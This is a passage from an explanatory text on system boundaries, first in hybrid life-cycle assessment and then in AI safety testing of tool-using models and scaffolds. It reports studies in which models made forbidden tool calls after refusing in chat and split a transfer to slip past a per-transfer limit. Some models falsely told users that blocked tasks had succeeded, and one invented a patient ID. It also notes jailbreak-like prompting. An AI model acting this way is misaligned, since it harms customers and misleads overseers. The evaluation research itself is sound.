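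### How analysts build a hybrid estimate

A hybrid estimate uses detailed process data for the main parts of a product and takes the rest from an input-output table. *A Unifying Theory of Hybrid Life-Cycle Assessment* (Weinold and Majeau-Bettez, 2025) borrows Donald Rumsfeld's terms for two kinds of gap that this can fill. A "known unknown" is an input the analyst knows about but has no production data for, such as a solvent on a factory's list of purchases. The analyst can use the average for the chemical industry instead. An "unknown unknown" is an input the analyst isn't aware of. For example, carmakers in general buy computer services, so a particular car plant probably does too, even if nobody recorded it.

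For unknown unknowns, the basic calculation is short:

c = α × a × p

Here p is the price of the product, a is the amount its industry spends on some input per dollar of sales, and c is the amount of that input to add. The factor α is 1 if the process data lack the input and 0 if they already include it. Suppose a car costs $20,000 and carmakers spend one cent per dollar of sales on computer services. If the process data contain no computer services, the analyst adds $200 of them, along with all the emissions of their supply chain. Suppose carmakers also spend ten cents per dollar on steel, which the process data already include. Without α, the analyst would count $2,000 of steel twice.

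Analysts avoid double counting by setting α correctly, which takes judgement. An expert can do this for one car but not for thousands of processes. Agez, Wood and colleagues (2020), in *Hybridization of complete PLCA and MRIO databases*, automated it with four rules, illustrated with the production of a steel pipe. The software adds no more hydroelectricity, because the process data already include it, and no coal-fired electricity, because that does the same job. It leaves out iron ore, because the database's compilers match the mass going into a process to the mass coming out, and more ore would upset the balance. It also leaves out solid fuels, because the compilers check those carefully for metal production, so if they are absent the plant presumably doesn't use them.

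These rules are deliberately cautious, so some truncation will remain. For example, if the process data include any input from a product group, the software assumes they include all of it.

The method just described is called tiered hybrid analysis. In integrated hybrid analysis, the analyst subtracts the detailed processes from the input-output table so that no flow is counted twice. Weinold and Majeau-Bettez show that the four hybrid methods in the literature reduce mathematically to these two. In one of their examples, subtraction still leaves an error. A car plant uses electricity from new solar cells, wind and hydropower. The analyst has detailed data only for the new solar cells and fills in the rest from the electricity sector, whose average also includes nuclear power and older solar cells. Even after the analyst subtracts the new solar cells from the sector, the analysis still attributes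 some nuclear and older solar power to the plant, which used neither.

Suh reports an integrated analysis of linoleum flooring. The original study covered 174 processes but left out pesticides, many additives, solvents and capital goods, among other things. When the analysts filled these gaps with data from an American input-output table, most environmental impacts rose by about 20 percent, and toxic effects on land ecosystems rose by 75 percent. They also estimated the impacts from the table alone, using its average for "miscellaneous flooring material". These estimates were on average only 3 percent above the original study's results, but single impacts ranged from 80 percent below to 125 percent above, so coarse data can be roughly right on average and still badly wrong about the impact a reader cares about.

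### Corrections to a whole database

Agez and colleagues applied their four rules to ecoinvent, a widely used process database, and filled its gaps with data from EXIOBASE, a table of the world economy. The carbon footprints of the corrected processes rose by a median of 7 percent and a mean of 14 percent. The main missing inputs were travel agencies and transport support services, followed by other business services. About three quarters of the average correction came from a process's own missing inputs, and the rest from gaps in its suppliers' data. This supports the suspicion that missing suppliers are now a bigger problem in databases than supply chains that stop too early.

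Omissions are more likely to distort some comparisons than others. Renewable energy depends heavily on services and equipment, so the corrections to solar and wind power were large relative to their small footprints. Agez and colleagues think that an uncorrected comparison between a wind farm and a solar plant could easily be wrong, while one between a coal plant and a gas plant probably would not be.

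Two years later, in *Correcting remaining truncations in hybrid life cycle assessment database compilation*, Agez, Muller and colleagues (2022) added missing capital goods, such as factories and machines, whose production caused 24 percent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions in 2007. They expanded EXIOBASE's list of 35 emissions to about 1,800, mostly by assuming that industries elsewhere pollute like their American counterparts. They also found a way to correct nearly 1,000 processes for which they had no reliable price. Depending on the process and the type of impact, the corrections ranged from a few percent to a threefold increase. The median correction was between 6 and 50 percent for ten of the 13 impacts studied, and 202 percent for land use.

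These percentages aren't directly comparable with Lenzen's, because a correction is a share of the original, incomplete result and a truncation error is a share of the complete one. If a correction raises the result by a fraction r, the original study missed r/(1 + r) of the corrected total. The mean carbon correction of 14 percent therefore means that 12 percent was missing, and the median land correction of 202 percent that 67 percent was missing. A truncation error of 50 percent corresponds to a correction of 100 percent.

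Even so, the carbon figures are well below most earlier ones. Weinold and Majeau-Bettez cite estimates of 21 to 32 percent for one Australian database and an average of 50 percent for another. The cautious rules must explain part of the difference, and ecoinvent may also be more complete. Inaba (2026) notes in *Cut-off criteria* that databases now offer stand-in data for many inputs that analysts would once have excluded.

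### Whether hybrid estimates are more accurate

A hybrid estimate is nearly always larger than the process result it starts from, but it isn't necessarily more accurate. *Hybrid life cycle assessment (LCA) does not necessarily yield more accurate results* (Yang, Heijungs and Brandão, 2017) makes this point with an invented economy of five industries, small enough to solve completely. The product under study is a kilogram of popcorn.

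| To make | Corn (kg) | Wheat (kg) | Energy (MJ) | Machines | Direct CO₂ (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kg of popcorn | 0.5 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.03 | 1 |
| 1 kg of corn | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 2 |
| 1 kg of wheat | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 7 |
| 1 MJ of energy | 0 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.04 | 1.5 |
| 1 machine | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 3 |

With all the loops included, the complete footprint is 2.39 kg of carbon dioxide for a kilogram of corn, 1.79 kg for a megajoule of energy and 3.54 kg for a machine. The true footprint of the popcorn is therefore

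1 + (0.5 × 2.39) + (0.7 × 1.79) + (0.03 × 3.54) = 3.55 kg

Now suppose the analyst has no data on corn. Without it the result falls to 2.36 kg, which is 34 percent too low.

To fill the gap, the analyst uses an input-output table, but the table combines corn and wheat in a single agriculture sector. In a year the economy produces 50 kg of corn at $2 per kilogram and 100 kg of wheat at $1.40, worth $240 in total. Growing the corn directly emits 100 kg and growing the wheat emits 700 kg, so the sector averages 3.33 kg per dollar, while corn alone emits only 1 kg per dollar. Including the supply chain raises the sector average to 3.51 kg per dollar. The popcorn needs one dollar's worth of corn, so the hybrid estimate is 2.36 + 3.51 = 5.87 kg, which is 65 percent too high. This error is nearly twice as large as the error before the analyst filled the gap.

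The extra error is an aggregation error, which arises when a sector average stands in for something unlike the average. If the analyst leaves a gap empty, the error equals the missing part's true contribution, and if the analyst fills it, the error is the difference between the estimate and that contribution. Filling a single gap therefore reduces the error as long as the estimate is less than twice the true value. Here the corn contributes 1.20 kg and the estimate of 3.51 kg is almost three times that, so filling the gap increases the error. When Yang and colleagues cut wheat's direct emissions to 2 kg per kilogram, the estimate for corn exceeded the true value by only about a fifth, and the hybrid result became the more accurate one.

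Yang and colleagues also prove that if an input-output table is as detailed as the process data, the two methods give the same answer. They don't reject hybrid estimates, but think analysts should check each gap first. Electricity is usually a good candidate because it tends to have its own sector. Cabbage is a poor one because even a separate vegetable sector averages over crops with very different environmental impacts.

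Pomponi and Lenzen (2018), in *Hybrid life cycle assessment (LCA) will likely yield more accurate results*, accept the proof but argue that real economies are nothing like this one. The popcorn industries buy very little from each other, so the effects of a purchase die out quickly. The rate depends on the dominant eigenvalue of A, which is roughly the factor by which emissions are multiplied from one distant tier to the next. It was 0.5 in the example with manufacturing and energy. Pomponi and Lenzen calculate 0.12 for the popcorn economy, 0.71 for the United States and 0.39 for Rwanda, the lowest of the real economies they list. Stopping early therefore leaves out much more in a real economy. Over three tiers, a factor of 0.12 shrinks emissions to about 0.2 percent of their starting level, while a factor of 0.7 leaves about 34 percent.

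This is a strong reply to someone who stops at a given tier, but Yang and colleagues removed one direct ingredient and followed everything else to the end. A low eigenvalue makes that omission look somewhat less serious than it would be in practice, but it doesn't affect whether wheat is a good substitute for corn.

Pomponi and Lenzen also tested a version of the popcorn economy in which the industries depend more on each other. Corn, wheat and machines need twice as much energy, corn farming uses far more machinery, and the energy industry runs largely on biofuel made from corn. They report that leaving out corn now causes an error of 70.8 percent, slightly more than the 70.0 percent from merging corn with wheat. But the percentages in their accepted manuscript don't match its totals, which are 8.78 kg for the complete system, 2.35 kg without corn and 15.93 kg with the two crops merged.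 Those totals imply an error of 73 percent from leaving out corn and 81 percent from merging the crops, which would make merging the larger error.

Solving their printed equations with consumer purchases unchanged gives different totals again. The complete footprint is 6.93 kg. Leaving out corn makes it 66 percent too low, and merging the crops makes it 25 percent too high. These figures clearly support Pomponi and Lenzen, but largely because of the biofuel. Once the energy supply depends on corn, leaving out corn omits a large part of the footprint. Corn also becomes most of the agriculture sector, so the sector average moves closer to corn's own footprint.

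Their case about aggregation is more convincing. In the original example, wheat emits five times as much as corn per dollar. When they changed the ratio to two, the error of the input-output estimate fell from 64 to 25 percent. National tables typically have 50 to 500 sectors, and statisticians can split the ones that matter. One Australian project went from 106 sectors to 1,284. For example, it separated rice from other grains because rice needs so much water. In a test from Lenzen's earlier chapter, merging randomly chosen pairs of Australian products mostly shifted their results by less than 50 percent, so filling a gap with such an estimate is better than ignoring it. Merging a hundred products into one produced larger deviations, though real tables usually group products that are somewhat alike.

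The later work on ecoinvent gives some idea of how often the popcorn problem occurs. Agez and colleagues found in 2020 that the carbon footprint more than doubled for only about 1 percent of the processes. Some of these increases were trivial in absolute terms, such as the footprint of a kilogram of Canadian tap water, which rose from 0.016 to 0.058 grams. For the ten largest nontrivial increases, they judged that the sector average did not represent the process. Solar glass, for instance, is an unusual product within the glass industry. Wrong prices also distort the results, since a price that is ten times too high makes the correction ten times too large. The worst aggregation errors therefore seem to be rare and fairly easy to spot, but smaller ones could be common and go unnoticed because there is no complete process database to check the results against.

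Pomponi and Lenzen are probably right about most products. Their gaps consist largely of many small services, and the errors in so many separate estimates should partly cancel. Yang and colleagues are right about a product like popcorn, which has one large gap in a mixed sector such as agriculture. An analyst can often tell from the sector which situation applies. Weinold and Majeau-Bettez say that hybrid analysis captures more of the emissions but makes the total less certain. They recommend replacing the coarse data with specific data step by step, which narrows the range again.

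### Whether a complete boundary is the right goal

In a separate 2017 article, which Pomponi and Lenzen quote, Yi Yang questioned whether the complete footprint is the right goal, as the dispute so far has presumed. Yang objects that using an economy-wide boundary means assuming that every process in the economy grows or shrinks a little whenever the product's output does. In reality, a supplier may have stock or spare capacity, and some suppliers won't respond at all.

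Pomponi and Lenzen reply that input-output tables were never meant to forecast change. The tables use averages to describe how industries depended on each other in some past year, and the paper's title uses "accurate" in that sense. This defence is reasonable, but it limits what the paper shows. A complete boundary suits attributional accounting, which shares out existing burdens. But in consequential accounting, an analyst can make the answer worse by including processes that the decision under study would not affect.

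Suh describes a German study of a passenger car in which the input-output method gave ammonia emissions about forty times higher than process analysis did. Almost the whole difference came from food in company lunchrooms and at business meals. German law requires larger companies to provide lunchrooms, so the statistics count those meals as part of making cars. In 2020, Agez and colleagues left out food that companies buy for their employees, reasoning that people would still eat if the factory made nothing. They kept hotel and restaurant services, however, and in 2022 they attributed much of the huge correction for land use to the farmland that supplies those services. Someone dividing the world's farmland among its products has to assign the lunches to some product and may reasonably choose the car, but someone deciding whether to buy the car should leave most of them out.

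## Testing the same request with and without tools

AI evaluators can measure what a narrow boundary misses by running a nested evaluation, which tests the same cases at two or more boundaries, each containing the one before. They have no equivalent of the economy-wide table that LCA analysts can use to estimate their gaps. The easiest way to widen the boundary is to test a model alone and then with tools.

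The tester who asked the bank's assistant for an unapproved wire transfer would send the same request again, this time giving the model tools it may call. If the model, the request and the settings stay the same, any change in behaviour should come from the tools. In practice, testers rarely manage to change only the tools.

A short program can check a tool call because it consists of a name and some arguments, whereas someone has to judge whether a written reply is a refusal. Gupta and colleagues wrote 20 fixed rules for checking tool calls. One kind of rule flags a call if a required approval field is empty or contains something like "skip_approval". Another flags any call that asks for protected health information. The rules also flagged between 1.4 and 3.4 percent of harmless runs, depending on the model, so a few of the reported violations may be false alarms.

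### Conditioned divergence

Gupta and colleagues wrote 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law, half of them harmful. Each harmful request has three versions: plain chat, tools with ordinary prompting, and tools with a more forceful prompt that resembles attempts to get around safeguards. This gives 384 matched sets per model.

Comparing overall refusal rates would not show whether a model acts on the same requests it refuses in chat. They therefore calculate the conditioned divergence, which is the share of harmful requests refused in chat that lead to an unsafe tool call when tools are present:

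D = (requests refused in chat that lead to an unsafe call with tools) / (all requests refused in chat)

For example, Qwen3-14B refused about 289 of the 384 harmful requests in chat. With tools and ordinary prompting, about 150 of those 289 led to an unsafe call, so D is 52 percent. These are the results for all five models, in percent:

| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe calls, all harmful requests | D, ordinary prompting | D, forceful prompting |
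|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75 | 54 | 52 | 66 |
| Mistral 7B | 44 | 35 | 29 | 35 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76 | 29 | 23 | 23 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63 | 17 | 13 | 11 |
| Command R 7B | 67 | 11 | 10 | 10 |

Qwen and Llama refuse equally often in chat, but Qwen's divergence is more than twice as high, so chat refusal rates are a poor way to rank models for use with tools. A tester can still learn something about a particular request from a chat refusal. The table implies that Llama made unsafe calls on about 23 percent of the requests it had refused in chat and about 48 percent of the rest. For Qwen the figures are 52 and 62 percent, so its refusals are hardly informative. Llama's numbers are less certain than the others, because its overall rate of unsafe calls was 45 to 61 percent in further experiments in the same paper, instead of 29 percent.

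The system prompt (the deployer's standing instructions) often mattered more than forceful wording from the user. With safety reminders in the system prompt, Gemma's divergence fell from 25 to 3 percent and Qwen's from 63 to 39 percent. A bank should therefore run the test with the instructions it will use in deployment.

Gupta and colleagues also looked for a cause inside the models. Earlier research had found that a model's internal activity shifts in a characteristic direction when it refuses. Gupta and colleagues estimated this direction from the average difference in activity between harmful and harmless chat prompts, then scored each run by how far its activity lay along it. Adding tools lowered the score in four of the five models, all except Llama. The score also predicted behaviour fairly well. Given one safe and one unsafe run, the unsafe run had the lower score 76 to 86 percent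 of the time.

To test whether the weaker signal causes the unsafe calls, the researchers reset it to its chat value while the model was running with tools. This prevented 13 percent of unsafe calls in Llama, 20 to 34 percent in three other models, and 90 percent in Gemma, mostly because the models stopped calling tools. Of the calls they still made, 80 to 96 percent were unsafe. The signal seems to influence whether a model acts much more than how safely it acts, and in most of the models it explains only a minority of the failures.

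### What else changes when testers add tools

Gupta and colleagues accept that they cannot separate the effect of the tools from that of the different wording. For example, an order to use the student record tool may be more persuasive than a general request for a student's history.

*Tool Specifications Matter* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B as a chatbot and as an agent, keeping the user's requests the same word for word. The model refused 58 percent of harmful requests as a chatbot and only 3 percent as an agent. Only the format of the input differed. The agent version added a description of the agent's role, instructions for using tools, and tool specifications, which describe each tool and its arguments in JSON, a structured data format.

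To find out which addition mattered, they introduced them one at a time and measured how well a refusal score like Gupta and colleagues' could tell harmful requests from harmless ones. In this table, 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means chance:

| Input | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 0.927 | 0.901 | 0.921 |
| Role added | 0.933 | 0.894 | 0.916 |
| Tool instructions added | 0.891 | 0.863 | 0.885 |
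| Tool specifications added | 0.740 | 0.786 | 0.815 |
| Same, but specifications in plain text | 0.885 | 0.845 | 0.898 |
| Same, but specifications in JSON with nonsense words | 0.776 | 0.770 | 0.827 |

The specifications caused the largest drop in all three models. Padding a chat prompt to the same length had a much smaller effect, so length alone does not explain it. Rewriting the specifications as plain text reversed much of the drop. Replacing their words with nonsense but keeping the JSON made little difference. The formatting apparently matters more than what the tools do. Pan and colleagues suggest that models learn during training to associate this format with taking action.

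The table measures internal activity, and the fall from 58 to 3 percent comes from one small model. A safeguard that Pan and colleagues built provides better evidence about behaviour. Before an agent acts, the safeguard prompts the same model to assess whether the request is safe, with the tools described in either JSON or plain text. Switching from JSON to plain text raised refusals of harmful requests from 6 to 72 percent for Llama 3.1 8B and from 37 to 73 percent for Qwen3 8B. Refusals rose only from 71 to 80 percent for Gemini 3.1 Flash, and fell from 66 to 57 percent for GPT-5.4 mini. GPT-5.4 mini handled more requests correctly overall with plain text, so it was probably refusing too many harmless ones with JSON. The large effect of JSON on refusals may therefore be specific to small open models.

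Tests that add tools also tend to add an instruction to use them. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues, 2026) separated the effects of the tools and the instruction in eight open-weight models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. Llama 3.1 8B refused 94 percent of harmful requests in chat, and 96 percent when a system prompt encouraged tool use but no tools were present. When tools were present but the model was instructed to answer in prose, it refused 40 percent. When the prompt told it to make the tool call, it refused 10 percent. Across the eight models, refusals fell by 16 to 84 percentage points from the first condition to the last, and the presence of tools accounted for 35 to 88 percent of that fall.

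However, the scoring method also changes between the two conditions, with a judge model reading the replies when there are no tools and a program looking for harmful calls when there are. If the program misses harmful advice given without a call, the true fall in refusals is even larger. Rodríguez and colleagues also found that the models' internal activity still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones when tools were present. The models seem to detect the harm but need a stronger signal of it before they refuse.

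### Attempted and completed violations

When a model does make a forbidden call, the surrounding system may still stop it. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, tried to measure attempts and completed violations separately. They simulated a bank that limits each transfer to $1,000 and forbids customers to split larger sums. Each prompt ran in three settings: without tools, with tools and no enforcement, and with tools and a block on forbidden transfers. The prompts and the bank's policy were identical in all three. These are the percentages of runs with a violation, where a violation means bad advice in text and an attempted or completed transfer with tools:

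| Type of prompt | Llama 3.1 70B, text | Llama 3.1 70B, tools | Mistral 7B, text | Mistral 7B, tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | 63 | 0 | 0 |
| Transfer described as an internal adjustment | 0 | 85 | 0 | 76 |
| Arithmetic needed first | 0 | 82 | 18 | 57 |
| Claim of special authority | 0 | 44 | 2 | 26 |
| Emergency | 0 | 12 | 18 | 18 |

In Yu and colleagues' results, Llama complied perfectly in text, but Mistral broke the policy in up to 18 percent of text runs, although they write in their abstract that both models complied perfectly. For emergencies, Mistral broke the policy at the same rate with and without tools. The rates with and without tools also measure different things, since a model without tools can't attempt a transfer. Rodríguez and colleagues add that the experiment never shows a model the tools while asking for a written answer, so it can't separate the effect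 of seeing a tool from the effect of being free to use it.

Yu and colleagues report that on the arithmetic prompts, Llama attempted a violation in 82 percent of runs with the block on and completed one in 41 percent of runs with it off. They conclude that enforcement hid about half of the unsafe attempts. But the 41 percent comes from the setting where transfers weren't blocked, so enforcement can't explain the difference. The denominators may explain it, because the researchers ran 50 prompts of each type per setting but give a sample of 100 for this comparison. Forty-one violations are 82 percent of 50 runs and 41 percent of 100, so Llama may have broken the rule equally often in both settings.

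The distinction between attempted and completed transfers is worth keeping even if this result is wrong. Suppose an assistant attempts 1,000 forbidden transfers a year and the payment system stops 99 percent of them, so ten go through. If the bank switches to a model that makes 3,000 attempts, 30 will go through. A short test could easily record no completed transfers for either model, but counting attempts would reveal the difference.

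The policy-checking software that Cartagena and Teixeira tested provides firmer evidence that harm can fall without a matching fall in attempts. It reduced leaks of personal data by 6 to 31 percentage points, with the smallest reduction for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the largest for GLM-4.7. The rate of forbidden attempts changed by at most 4.5 points for any model, which could be due to chance. The experiment was too small to reliably detect changes of less than about 10 points, so the software may still have deterred some attempts.

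A model may attempt a prohibited action because it expects access controls to enforce the rules, not because it is indifferent to them. In one run, Claude recognised that the user was trying to manipulate it but still requested four production passwords and keys, reasoning that the access controls would decide whether the user had permission. The controls blocked the requests. In a deployment without those controls, the same reasoning would have exposed the passwords and keys.

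A count of blocked attempts also misses any attempt the block fails to recognise. In an example from Yu and colleagues, a model split a $2,000 payment into two $1,000 transfers, which would pass a check that looks at each transfer separately. Testers should also keep a run going after a block to see what the model does next. Cartagena and Teixeira noticed that some models stop, some try other tools, and some tell the user that the blocked task succeeded.

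Gupta and colleagues recorded the tool calls without executing them, so they counted only attempts. The model that refused to pull a patient's record but requested it in the same turn had not been given a patient number by the user, so it made up "12345". In a real hospital, that call might have retrieved a stranger's record or nothing.

### Models that rarely call tools

Most of these experiments used small or fairly old models. Yu and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B, and Gupta and colleagues' largest model was also Llama 3.1 70B. Cartagena and Teixeira tested six models at or near the frontier in February 2026, so their study is the best guide to stronger systems, although newer models have since replaced several of the six. The study covers six regulated domains, including pharmaceuticals, finance and law, and uses three system prompts: a neutral one, one with safety reminders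 and one that encourages tool use.

Cartagena and Teixeira scored the text and the tool calls from the same run, so they measured whether a model's words match its actions, not the effect of adding tools. Their study has no chat condition, although Gupta and colleagues describe it as posing each request once in chat and once with tools. With the prompt that encourages tool use, GPT-5.2 attempted a forbidden call in 79 percent of the runs where it refused in text, against 7 percent for Claude. With safety reminders, the figure ranged from 1 percent for Claude to 31 percent for DeepSeek V3.2. Cartagena and Teixeira scored only the text of the final reply, so in some of these runs the model may have fetched the data and then declined to reveal it. That is still forbidden access, but less harmful than a leak.

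Claude also looks much safer than the rest on the study's main measure, the share of runs without a forbidden call. These are the percentages with the neutral prompt:

| Model | Runs with no forbidden call | Runs with no tool call at all | No forbidden call, among runs with at least one call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80 | 74 | 24 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33 | 21 | 15 |
| GPT-5.2 | 31 | 22 | 11 |
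| Kimi K2.5 | 30 | 19 | 14 |
| GLM-4.7 | 23 | 14 | 11 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21 | 7 | 14 |

A run without any tool call can't contain a forbidden one, so a model that seldom uses tools will score well whatever its reasons, which can be misleading. DeepSeek's share of safe runs rose from 21 to 50 percent when the system prompt *encouraged* tool use, largely because the share of runs with no tool calls rose from 7 to 35 percent. Among the runs where it did use a tool, the safe share rose only from 14 to 22 percent.

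Cartagena and Teixeira conclude that Claude's advantage comes mainly from avoiding tools rather than from better judgement about policy, but their results are not enough to establish this. Making no call is often the right response to a request for forbidden data, and the last column excludes every run in which a model made no call. To tell caution from a general reluctance to use tools, a tester needs to know how often the model calls tools for similar but harmless requests. Command R 7B's low divergence, for instance, is partly due to a general reluctance to use tools.

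*Before Retrieval Begins* compares how often models fetch the same web page when it comes with a harmful task and when it comes with a request to summarise it. Seven open-weight models fetched the page for 95 to 100 percent of the harmless requests and 8 to 90 percent of the harmful ones. Three closed models, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, fetched it for 93 to 99 percent of the harmless requests and 21 to 44 percent of the harmful ones. All ten models therefore used the tool readily for harmless requests and less often for harmful ones.

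Mistral 7B held back the most, fetching the page for only 7.8 percent of harmful requests, but it often gave a harmful answer from memory instead. The total harm rate has two parts:

P(harm) = P(call) × P(harm | call) + P(no call) × P(harm | no call)

Mistral fetched the page in 7.8 percent of runs, and its answers were harmful in all of them. When it didn't fetch the page, 64.5 percent of its answers were harmful, so the overall rate was 0.078 × 1 + 0.922 × 0.645, or about 67 percent. A tester who counted harmful answers only when Mistral fetched the page would have reported 7.8 percent. For the bank's assistant, runs without a tool call matter when the harm is bad advice. They add nothing to the rate when the harm is an unauthorised transfer, because the assistant can't send money without a tool.

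Refusal training on text sometimes carries over to tool calls. The same study trained each open-weight model on 80 written refusals that contained no tool calls. In three models, harmful page fetches fell by 20 to 62 percentage points while harmless ones stayed at 95 percent or more. The other four became less willing or less able to use the tool properly, and three of them stopped using it for harmless requests or produced garbled calls. Developers who use this kind of training should therefore check harmless tool use as well as harmful calls.

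Newer frontier models have been tested both with and without tools, but not on the same requests. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 on cybersecurity cases in its coding agent, Claude Code, but also refused more harmless ones. In September, it reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, and it evaluated the misuse of coding and computer-use agents separately. Separate tests can show whether each kind of behaviour is improving, but calculating a conditioned divergence requires giving the model the same requests in both settings.

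## Testing scaffolds and whole tasks

A scaffold, which many researchers call a harness, can change which tools a model has. It can also divide a customer's request into smaller questions, send each one to a separate call of the model and combine the answers, or have a second call review every action before it runs. To measure a scaffold's effect, an evaluator gives the same model the same tasks in several scaffolds.

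Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, did this with the February 2026 versions of six models: GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6, Mistral Large 2, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 4 Maverick. Gringras registered the hypotheses and main analysis before collecting the data. Each model answered up to 2,617 questions from four benchmarks. BBQ tests for social bias, and TruthfulQA tests for common misconceptions. A combination of XSTest and OR-Bench tests whether a model refuses dangerous requests without also refusing harmless ones. The fourth benchmark tests for sycophancy, meaning agreement with whatever opinion the user has expressed. After exclusions, Gringras had 60,112 scored answers.

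| Configuration | How it works | Safe answers | Change from direct call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct call | The model answers in one step | 75.9% | – |
| ReAct | The model alternates between reasoning and using tools, for up to five rounds | 75.1% | −0.8 points |
| Critic | A second call to the same model reviews the answer, and the first may revise it once | 75.0% | −0.8 points |
| Map-reduce | The model splits the question into parts, answers each separately and combines the answers | 68.6% | −7.3 points |

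Failing to find a difference between two configurations doesn't show that they are equivalent. Gringras therefore decided in advance that a difference of less than 2 points would be too small to matter, and tested whether the data could rule out a larger one. The data ruled out a larger difference for ReAct and the critic, but map-reduce caused about one extra failure in every 14 questions.

The study's system boundary is narrow. ReAct had only a calculator, a scratchpad and a search of the question's own text, and it used a tool in about a quarter of its runs. The result is therefore weak evidence about an agent that can browse the web or move money. None of the benchmarks measure help with weapons or a tendency to scheme. Gringras also built the test software mainly with Opus 4.6, one of the models under test. Without Opus's results, the loss from map-reduce is 5.6 points.

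### Why splitting the question lowered the scores

Three of the four benchmarks are multiple choice. In map-reduce, each call that answers one part of the question (a worker) receives only that part. Gringras recorded what the calls received in 150 map-reduce runs. The original question included answer options in 75 of them, but options reached the first worker in none of the runs, the second in three and the third in five. The last call received the full question again, but had to choose an option using answers from workers that mostly hadn't received the options.

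Gringras then gave the options back to every worker and repeated the test on 200 questions from BBQ and TruthfulQA. These are the numbers of safe answers:

| Model | Direct call | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 158 | 143 | 143 |

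The repair recovered 91 percent of Opus's loss, 40 to 66 percent of the loss for three other models, and none of Llama's. The repair also included an instruction to the workers to consider the options, so these percentages only roughly indicate how much of the loss the missing options caused.

Results also depend on how a scaffold is implemented. On 50 BBQ questions, DeepSeek's score fell 28 points with Gringras's map-reduce scaffold but only 4 with a version from LangChain, a popular toolkit for building agents. In the LangChain version, the workers also receive the original question. An evaluator who reports only testing "a map-reduce scaffold" therefore omits important information about what each call receives.

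The same cause could create a real safety problem for a bank, though not this exact loss, since a bank's customers don't write in multiple choice. Suppose a customer asks the assistant to pay a bill only if £500 will remain in the account. A worker that receives only "pay the bill" cannot respect the condition.

### The effect of question format

The missing options led Gringras to test the question format separately. Five models answered 220 questions both as multiple choice and in their own words:

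| Benchmark | Multiple choice | Own words | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 points |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 points |
| BBQ | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 points |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 points |

The answer format changed the safety scores by about 5 to 20 points and can change which model looks best. GPT-5.2 resisted sycophancy more often than Opus in multiple choice (57 versus 42 percent), but less often when the models answered in their own words (60 versus 75 percent).

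Part of the gap may come from the scoring, since a program reads the chosen option in multiple choice, while another language model judges free-text answers. Gringras therefore treats the gap as a property of the whole test procedure, not as a change in the models' underlying safety. The gap's size varies by model and benchmark, so an evaluator can't correct for it with a fixed adjustment. Testing in the format that users will see is simpler, and for a bank's assistant that is mostly free text.

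### When an average hides opposite effects

Judging only by the average over models, map-reduce seems to have no effect on sycophancy. These are the percentages of answers in which each model resisted the user's opinion. Gemini is missing because its answers came from a different Gemini model.

| Model | Direct call | Map-reduce | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 49.0 | 32.2 | −16.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5 | 45.8 | +3.3 |
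| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6 | 30.4 | −4.2 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2 | 33.4 | +1.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 11.0 | 29.8 | +18.8 |
| All five | 33.8 | 34.2 | +0.4 |

The effect of the scaffold depends on the model, which statisticians call an interaction effect. The average change is +0.4 points. Opus's change of −16.8 is 17.2 points below that average, and Llama's change of +18.8 is 18.4 points above it. These two deviations almost cancel in the average, but anyone who deploys Opus in this scaffold gets the full 16.8-point loss.

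One possible cause is how much information about the user each model passes to its workers. Opus included the user's politics, values or opinions in half of its sets of sub-questions, and Llama in a quarter. Both resisted the user's opinion much more often when they omitted these details. Gringras looked for this pattern only after seeing the results, so it is a hypothesis to test.

Gringras also reports that the type of scaffold explains 0.5 percent of the variance in the answers, against 15.1 percent for the choice of benchmark. A scaffold can explain this little variance and still cause an extra failure in every 14 questions, largely because each answer is either safe or unsafe. If a share p of the answers is safe, their variance is p(1 − p), which is 0.19 when p is about 0.74. The four configurations' averages of 75.9, 75.1, 75.0 and 68.6 percent have a variance of only about 0.0009,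 or roughly 0.4 percent of 0.19. The benchmarks explain more because their average scores are much further apart, from 34 percent for sycophancy to 91 percent for BBQ. The 0.5 percent also excludes scaffold effects that differ between models.

Huyut (2026), in *The Harness Is the Model*, looked for the same kind of interaction in a simulated retail bank, where four open-weight models each handled 156 cases in five scaffolds. Averaged over the models, accuracy varied little between scaffolds, from 87 to 92 percent. But one Qwen model ranged from 82 percent, the lowest of the four models, when it had to search for the bank's rules, to 94 percent, the highest, when a second call reviewed its actions. One of the DeepSeek models varied by only 2 points. The test for an interaction was inconclusive (p = 0.07), so the rankings are less certain than Gringras's much larger study would suggest.

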